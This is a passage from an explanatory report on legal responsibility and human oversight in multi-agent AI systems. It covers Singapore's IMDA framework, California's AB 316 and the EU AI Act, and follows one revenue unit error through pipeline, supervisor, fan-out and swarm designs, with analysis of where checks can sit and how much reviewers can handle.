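In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos chooses its checkpoints by sorting IT requests according to how harmful and reversible a mistake would be and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Checkpoints like these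 work only if reviewers can keep up with the audits and approvals.

The framework also warns about conflicts that testing each agent alone would miss. A customer-support agent might offer refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA therefore recommends testing agents individually and together, but notes that this is harder when some belong to another company.

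The framework recommends that companies set out each side's obligations in their contracts with outside suppliers and ask for separate agent identities and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another supplier or give the agent less access. The framework is guidance rather than law, but a court might consider it when deciding what reasonable care required.

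### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, created by AB 316, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The victim still has to prove a claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the delivery case reached a California court, X, Y and Z would probably all count as having developed or used AI. Z couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that X's agent should have asked for an arrival time.

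The law might make little difference in a case like Alice's. The assistant's seller couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could use much the same facts to argue that nobody would have foreseen the hack.

### The EU AI Act's duties, and when they apply

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't determine who compensates a victim. It distinguishes mainly between providers, which develop AI systems and market them under their own names, and deployers, which use them professionally.

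As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to let people oversee and stop them (Article 14). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Article 26). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if technical standards are late.

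| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU strict liability for defective AI products | Products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

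High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are subject to these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Many multi-agent systems will never come under the high-risk duties. Arranging a fish delivery isn't on the list, so the Act wouldn't require X, Y or Z to log it even in 2028. If the three agents were screening job applicants, the duties would apply, but X would have to keep only the logs under its control. Those logs might show what X's agent sent to Y's, but not what Z's agent did.

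Article 25(4) partly addresses this. The provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of a tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment makes breaches subject to fines. But the rule is hard to follow if the provider doesn't know who the supplier will be until an agent picks one.

### Agents chosen at run time

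If Y always uses Z, a person can negotiate the contract, and engineers can test the two agents together and discover that they define "deadline" differently. Y's agent might instead search a directory of hauliers' agents for each delivery and choose Z because it is the cheapest that night.

| | Y chose Z in advance | Y's agent chooses Z during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected Z | A person at Y | Y's agent, under rules that Y set |
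| Terms between Y and Z | A negotiated contract | Probably standard terms that no one at Y has read |
| Testing the agents together | Possible before the first delivery | Possible only if Y tests every agent in the directory |
| What X knows | Y can name Z beforehand | X may learn about Z only after the failure |
| What a court might expect of Y | Checking Z and its agent | Limiting the choice to approved hauliers, and confirming the arrival time |

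In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, Srinivasan argues that the law isn't ready for AI agents that choose other companies' agents. Current rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system and that the victim can identify its developer. In these cases, both assumptions may be false.

Srinivasan identifies problems in three areas of law. The component parts doctrine, which governs when the makers of parts share liability for a finished product, assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent "assembled" a product from parts the developer never selected. *Respondeat superior*, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, fails when no one authorised the specific action. Rules on joint wrongdoers could divide the blame, but only if a record shows what each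 agent contributed.

The point about records is the strongest. Employers can be liable for acts within an employee's job that they never specifically approved, so the lack of specific approval matters less than Srinivasan suggests. A bigger obstacle to applying that rule is that an AI agent isn't a legal person or an employee. AB 316 denies the defence to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, which answers Srinivasan's objection that it doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence. It doesn't specify how to divide the loss between those defendants.

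Most of IMDA's working group thought the common law, with some adaptation, could handle many agent cases. Members also pointed out that someone chooses how much autonomy an agent has. Y didn't pick Z, but it decided to let an agent pick any haulier in the directory without checking the terms. A court could judge that decision much as it would judge a manager's decision to let staff hire subcontractors without checks.

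Software can also make contracts at run time. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case, a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore court held that the trades were binding. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, it considered what the programmer knew when writing the program.

However, those programs followed fixed rules. A language model may accept terms its developer never imagined, so the programmer's knowledge would be a poor guide. It is unclear whether courts would treat a contract between Y's and Z's agents the same way.

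The two sides disagree less about evidence. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff and an identity that links each agent to its developer. IMDA's group, which expected claimants to struggle to prove their cases, suggested studying record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions. For example, a court might presume that Y was at fault if Y couldn't produce its log. Either approach seems more urgent than a new theory of liability, because a court can't divide blame fairly without knowing what the agents passed to each other.

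Srinivasan also proposes rules for dividing the loss. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible, unless the developer shows otherwise. That would give the victim a clear first target, but in the delivery example the coordinating agent could be either X's agent, which started the job, or Y's agent, which selected Z.

### One owner, shared rules or neither

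Whether a choice made at run time causes legal trouble depends partly on what the companies agreed beforehand. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Delivery example | Basis for trust | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | X owns the broker and the haulier, and runs all three agents | X knows where each agent came from | X |
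| Federated governance | X, Y and Z have joined a freight platform with common rules | The platform or the agreement vouches for its members | Each company for its own agent, and the platform for what passes between them |
| Open environment | Y's agent finds Z's on the open internet | Verification, or none | Each company for its own agent, and otherwise only voluntary cooperation |

Under federated governance, the agreement can specify in advance who bears a loss and how to resolve disputes. The platform could also define every deadline as an arrival time. Y's agent could then choose at run time among hundreds of hauliers that had already accepted the same terms. In an open environment, the parties have no common agreement unless they create one.

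The agents form the same pipeline in all three rows. In the first row, X can read every log, stop any agent and correct the definition of a deadline. In the third, X's logs end with the message to Y, and X can't undo the truck booking without help from Y or Z.

Changing the pattern wouldn't restore that control. Even if X's agent acted as supervisor and sent work directly to the other two, X couldn't read their traces or shut them down without permission.

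Ownership may therefore matter more than the pattern. Reid and colleagues treat the boundaries that each link crosses as the central variable in governance. Singapore's framework describes sequential, supervisor and swarm designs, but allocates responsibility between teams and companies without distinguishing between them. These are judgements about governance, and neither publication compares the effects of ownership and pattern experimentally. Even when one company controls the whole system, the pattern still affects how easily an investigator can find a fault.

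A company that buys an agent from a vendor can stay in the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly running one agent. But a company can leave that tier without noticing if a customer sends an AI agent to deal with its chatbot. The system then includes an agent the company doesn't govern, and the company's log may record that agent's messages as the customer's own.

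## One extraction error followed through all four patterns

Multi-agent systems differ in who owns the agents, which models they run and what work they do, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern matters. Giving several patterns the same task makes the comparison fairer. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) did this with 10,000 company filings and measured accuracy, speed and cost, but not attribution. Following one hypothetical mistake through each pattern can fill part of that gap.

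### The Kulkarni benchmark

The filings were annual reports, quarterly reports and shorter announcements submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each system had to extract 25 items, such as revenue, the size of the board and the chief executive's salary. Kulkarni and Kulkarni built a pipeline, a fan-out with a merge agent, a supervisor with workers, and a self-correcting loop, in which a verifier criticises the results and another agent revises them up to three times. They did not test a swarm.

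They ran each design with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all of which are now old. The table gives the results for Claude, the most accurate of the five. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system extracts a wrong value or misses one.

| Design | F1 | Filings with all 25 items right | Median time | Cost relative to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
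| Pipeline | 0.903 | 64.8% | 38.7 s | 1.00 |
| Fan-out | 0.914 | 67.2% | 21.3 s | 1.18 |
| Supervisor | 0.929 | 71.8% | 46.2 s | 1.40 |
| Self-correcting loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | 74.1 s | 2.30 |

The designs ranked in the same order of accuracy with all five models, but the choice of model affected accuracy more than the choice of design. In the pipeline, F1 ranged from 0.812 with Mixtral to 0.903 with Claude.

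Most of the supervisor's lead over the pipeline came from second attempts rather than from dividing the work and combining the results. Workers scored their confidence in each value, and the supervisor reassigned any value that scored below 0.85. Without these retries, F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.908, slightly below the fan-out's score.

The paper's dollar amounts are about 40% of what its own token counts and list prices imply, so the cost ratios are safer to use. The abstract reports that an optimised supervisor recovered 89% of the loop's gain in accuracy at 1.15 times the pipeline's cost, but in the detailed results it recovered about half of the gain and cost about a fifth less than the pipeline.

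Errors seem to cluster in difficult filings. If they fell at random, a system that got about 90% of items right would complete only 8% of filings without a mistake, but the pipeline completed 64.8% without one. The other filings must have contained about seven errors each, so a reviewer who finds one wrong figure has good reason to check the rest.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni also sorted 500 errors by type, 125 from each design. Confusion over units, such as reading millions as thousands, accounted for 14.7% of the pipeline's errors, 14.2% of the fan-out's, 10.8% of the supervisor's and 4.2% of the loop's. Combined with the F1 scores, these shares suggest that the pipeline got the unit wrong in about 1.4% of items and the supervisor in about 0.8%. Both estimates are rough, partly because none of the four percentages matches a whole number of cases out of 125.

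The benchmark accepted any number within 2% of the true value. A revenue figure a thousand times too small therefore counted as one wrong item, the same as a figure 3% too high.

### A revenue figure a thousand times too small

Suppose a bank uses four agents to turn a manufacturer's annual report into a short credit note. The income statement gives revenue as 4,812 under the heading "in millions", meaning $4.812 billion. The agents read 4,812 as thousands, so the note gives revenue as $4.8 million. The bank's lending software then rejects the manufacturer's application for credit.

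The principal is the credit analyst who requested the note. The bank answers to the manufacturer for the rejection. Within the bank, the head of credit operations answers for the system, because the bank named that person the system's owner before the first run. This is the same in all four patterns, but the pattern affects which agent caused the error and which member of staff has to explain why no check caught it.

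Some obvious checks would miss this error. The verifier in the Kulkarni benchmark tested whether a company's assets equalled its liabilities plus equity. That equation still holds if an agent misreads the unit for the whole balance sheet, because every figure shrinks by the same factor. A useful check compares the extracted figure with a number that has its own unit, such as last year's revenue in the bank's database or a sentence in the report that mentions "$4.8 billion". Many filings also contain machine-readable tags that give the full value.

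### In a pipeline

The bank's pipeline has a reader that copies tables out of the report, an extractor that selects the figures, a checker and a writer. The reader copies the revenue row but leaves out the heading. The extractor receives "4,812" without a unit and assumes thousands. The checker confirms that the figures add up, and the writer puts $4.8 million in the note.

The reader caused the error, since the extractor would probably have used the right unit if it had seen the heading. The checker should have caught it, but only if it had the original report and instructions to check units. If the checker received only the extractor's figures, the engineer who designed the check should be held responsible for the missed error.

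The best place to stop the error is the gate after the reader, before any other agent has used the figure. A required unit field would have been empty, and software could have returned the table to the reader. At the next gate, a range check would have flagged the apparent 99.9% fall in revenue in a year. Reid and colleagues recommend checking every handoff with fixed rules like these or a separate model that flags implausible values.

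A check also needs a way to send work back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues, who planted faults in three multi-agent designs. Designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline fail. The faults were artificial, so the figure may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

To prove which component was at fault, an investigator needs the original report, the reader's output and the exact text the extractor received. If the heading is in the report but missing from the reader's output, the reader dropped it. If the heading is in the reader's output but missing from the extractor's input, the software between them dropped it.

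### Under a supervisor

In this version, a supervisor assigns the income statement to one worker, the company's debts to another and its business prospects to a third. The worker with the income statement returns "4,812", and the supervisor reads this as thousands.

Which agent is at fault depends on the wording of the brief. If the supervisor wrote "give revenue in thousands", the request was reasonable and the worker failed to convert the figure to 4,812,000. If it wrote "the figures are in thousands", it gave the worker false information. The worker returns the same four digits either way, so an investigator who has only the worker's answer can't tell which agent caused the error.

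The supervisor was in the best position to catch the error because no other agent saw both the company's revenue and the loan figure. The debt worker reported $900 million in loans, which would be 187 times the revenue. A confidence threshold like the one in the Kulkarni benchmark might not have helped, because a worker that copied the digits correctly could reasonably report high confidence.

The bank could have stopped the error when the supervisor sent the brief or when the worker returned the figure. A human reviewer might spot the problem in the brief, but only by comparing it with the report. The returned figure is easier to check automatically, especially if the worker has to include the table heading with each number. If that check fails, the supervisor can send the income statement out again without repeating the other two tasks. The person who maintains the supervisor's instructions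 should explain why the check was missed, because those instructions determine what goes into a brief and whether the supervisor compares the results.

The proof is in the brief and the worker's full trace, since the summary returned to the supervisor omits the heading. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for enforcing rules while agents run, would store the trace as a tree. Each worker's record would be attached to the instruction that started it, and the supervisor would not be allowed to replace the record with a summary. An investigator could then follow one branch from the wrong figure in the note back to the page it came from.

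### In a fan-out

In this fan-out, the dispatcher is ordinary code. It splits the report among three workers, one for the financial statements, one for the notes on debt and one for the managers' commentary. The income statement runs over two pages, with its heading on the first, but the dispatcher sends the first worker only the second page.

Without the heading, the worker assumes the figure is in thousands and returns $4.812 million. The commentary worker finds a sentence about revenue and returns $4.8 billion. The fourth agent, which merges the results, keeps the first figure because it is more precise and comes from the financial statements.

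The dispatcher caused the error by cutting the table, although the worker could have reported that the unit was missing. This kind of failure also appears in the benchmark, where text cut off at the limit of an agent's context accounted for 14.7% of the fan-out's errors and 5.8% of the pipeline's.

The merge agent should have caught the error, because it had two figures that differed by a factor of a thousand. Kulkarni and Kulkarni's merge agent settled conflicts with a confidence-weighted vote, which would be a poor rule here. The engineer who chose the merge rule should explain why such a large conflict wasn't sent to a person. If all three workers had read the same page without its heading, there might have been no conflict, since copies of a model often make the same mistake.

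An investigator would need a list of the pages each worker received, both revenue figures, and the merge agent's reason for choosing between them. The bank could have stopped the error when the first worker returned its figure or at the merge. It could also have prevented the error by testing whether the dispatcher kept tables whole.

### In a swarm

Now suppose four peers write their findings in a shared file. Agent A enters revenue as 4,812 and labels it "thousands". Agent B has found debts of 900 in a table labelled "millions", but changes its label to "thousands" to match the shared file. Agent C calculates that debt is 19% of revenue, and agent D writes the note.

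C's percentage is correct, because both amounts are too small by the same factor. A's entry is the decisive error, since B would probably have kept the right label if A had used it. But B removed the clearest sign of the mistake, the impossible ratio of debt to revenue. After that, correcting A's entry alone would leave the debt figure wrong.

None of the four agents was assigned to check units, so the head of credit operations has to explain the missed check as well as the system as a whole. That person let agents change figures in a shared file without giving a source.

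To reconstruct the error, an investigator needs every version of the file and a log of which agent opened it and when. The log would show that B read A's entry just before changing its own label. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, agents in a swarm have no global state, meaning each holds only its own context. A's trace therefore contains the original mistake but not B's response to it, and D's trace contains three consistent figures and no sign of a problem.

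A reviewer who read only the agents' messages would have missed all this. Checking changes to the file would have worked better. Software could reject any number without a unit and a page reference, and could alert someone when an agent changes a unit. Besanson suggests something similar for peers in general: a small component that holds the rules and that agents must consult before any action that affects another agent.

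### Counting the places to intervene

The graph determines how many oversight points are possible. These counts exclude the final check that any pattern allows before the bank uses the note.

| Pattern | Possible oversight points | With 4 agents | With 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of n agents | n − 1 gates between stages | 3 | 7 |
| Supervisor with w workers | 2w per round: w delegations and w returns | 6 per round | 14 per round |
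| Fan-out with w workers and a merge agent | w + 1: w returns and one merge | 4 | 8 |
| Swarm of n peers | n(n − 1) directed links | 12 | 56 |

The swarm has the most potential oversight points, but nobody knows before the run which of the 12 links the agents will use. They might use three links once each, or pass 40 messages along a single link. A builder can put a check on all 12, but can't assign a person to the important one in advance.

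Every pipeline run that finishes passes through the same three gates. A supervisor's contacts have a predictable form, but their number depends on how many rounds it orders and how many workers it uses in each. After three full rounds, the supervisor in this example would have had 18 chances to intervene, more than the swarm's 12 links. A fan-out has only four, but the merge is unusually valuable because someone can compare all the workers' results there.

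### When an oversight point is real

An oversight point doesn't protect anyone if the person there can't use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions: the person must be able to change the outcome, understand enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical limits, such as how much time and effort an intervention takes and how often the job requires one.

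The credit note's reviewer needs time, knowledge and authority. A screen that shows "Revenue: $4,812 thousand" above an approval button gives the reviewer no way to recognise the error. Showing the row and heading from the original report would fix that. The reviewer also needs permission to stop the automatic rejection, or it will go ahead even if they find the error.

These conditions matter for accountability too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how people feel rather than who should be held accountable, but their reaction was reasonable. A bank that gives a reviewer only an approval button shouldn't hold that reviewer responsible for a bad note.

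Time is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose the bank produces 200 credit notes a day, and a reviewer takes four minutes to open a report and check the figures, which allows 90 checks in six hours. Checking every note at all three pipeline gates would take 600 checks a day, or nearly seven reviewers. One person would have only 36 seconds for each check, which isn't long enough to find the right table.

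The bank could instead send the reviewer only the cases that an automatic check flags. Even then the reviewer needs some spare capacity, because cases don't arrive at regular intervals. Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory. If λ cases arrive each hour on average and one reviewer can handle μ an hour, the average wait before a check begins is

W = ρ / (μ − λ), where ρ = λ / μ

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. This reviewer can handle μ = 15 cases an hour. Suppose the lending software sends its rejection after 30 minutes unless someone stops it.

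| Cases arriving each hour | Share of capacity in use | Average wait | Cases that wait more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 18% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 57% |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |

Adding two cases an hour more than triples the average wait. Even at 12 cases an hour, when the average wait looks safe, the reviewer starts nearly one case in five after the rejection has gone out. Besanson, like IMDA, would have the software block any action that no one can review in time. The bank's software would hold the rejection until the reviewer reached the case, so an overloaded reviewer would delay decisions instead of missing errors.

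The calculation also assumes that the last check of the day is as careful as the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They draw on decades of automation research to argue that supervising a mostly reliable system wears down the attention and skill the job needs. They recommend rotating reviewers and designing deliberate pauses into the software.

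### What happened when reviewers fell behind

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

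The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The company's records would still list an approval for each of those changes, but an approval had become weaker evidence that anyone had examined the code.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. The extra checks may have been unnecessary, or the automatic reviewers the company added may have made up for them. He and colleagues warn that their measures could also miss defects that take longer to appear. The study covers one company and ordinary code review, so it can't show what would happen with credit notes.

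The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that automatic review solves the problem of volume. Automatic checks can run out of capacity too. The self-correcting loop in the Kulkarni benchmark was the most accurate design at 1,000 filings a day but the least accurate at 100,000, because time limits cut its corrections short.

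Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and watching for signs of strain, such as a growing queue or very short reviews. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The bank would have to decide this before its busy season, because a reviewer who is already behind is in a poor position to ask for help.

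### A supervisor over short pipelines

A bank could combine two of the patterns. Suppose the supervisor sends each of its three tasks to a short pipeline, in which an extractor finds the figures and a checker reviews them. The system now has seven agents. Each round has three delegations, three returns and three gates between an extractor and its checker, which makes nine possible oversight points. For p pipelines of k agents each, the formula is

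2p + p(k − 1) = p(k + 1)

The gates matter more than the higher total. The supervisor still decides what work to order, but it can't skip a checker, because the builder fixed the sequence of steps inside each pipeline. So the bank knows in advance where it can check units, however many rounds the supervisor orders.

If the supervisor wrongly tells an extractor that the figures are in thousands, the checker can catch the mistake by reading the heading in the report. This works only if the checker gets its rules from the builder, because a checker that relies on the supervisor's brief will repeat the error.

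The person who designed the checkers now has to explain a missed unit, while the person who maintains the supervisor's instructions is still responsible for the briefs. An investigator can compare two saved outputs inside the pipeline before turning to the supervisor's longer record. This design adds three agents and makes each result take longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar arrangement of orchestrator, workers and critic. According to the guide, the extra agents are worthwhile only when a task divides into parallel parts, when mistakes are hard to reverse, or when one agent can't reach the required quality.

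The table compares the four patterns and the hybrid for the bank's error.

| Pattern | Responsibility | Possible oversight points | Reconstruction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The reader dropped the heading; the checker's designer explains the miss | 3 gates, all known in advance | Easiest: compare saved inputs and outputs in order | Each stage waits for the one before, and later agents can't easily send work back |
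| Supervisor | The supervisor or a worker, depending on the brief; the person who maintains the supervisor's instructions explains the miss | 6 per round, with the number of rounds unknown | Good with the briefs and full worker traces, poor with summaries alone | More tokens and delay, and everything depends on one agent |
| Fan-out | The dispatcher cut the table; the engineer who chose the merge rule explains the miss | 3 returns and 1 merge | Easy within a branch; after the merge, only if each figure keeps its source | Workers can't correct each other before the merge |
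| Swarm | Agent A made the error and B hid it; the system's owner explains the miss | 12 links, with none certain to matter | Hardest: needs every read and write of the shared file | Extensive monitoring and slow investigations |
| Supervisor over three short pipelines | The supervisor or an extractor; the checkers' designer explains the miss | 9 per round, including a fixed gate in each pipeline | Compare outputs within a pipeline, then read the brief | Three more agents and a longer wait than under a plain supervisor |
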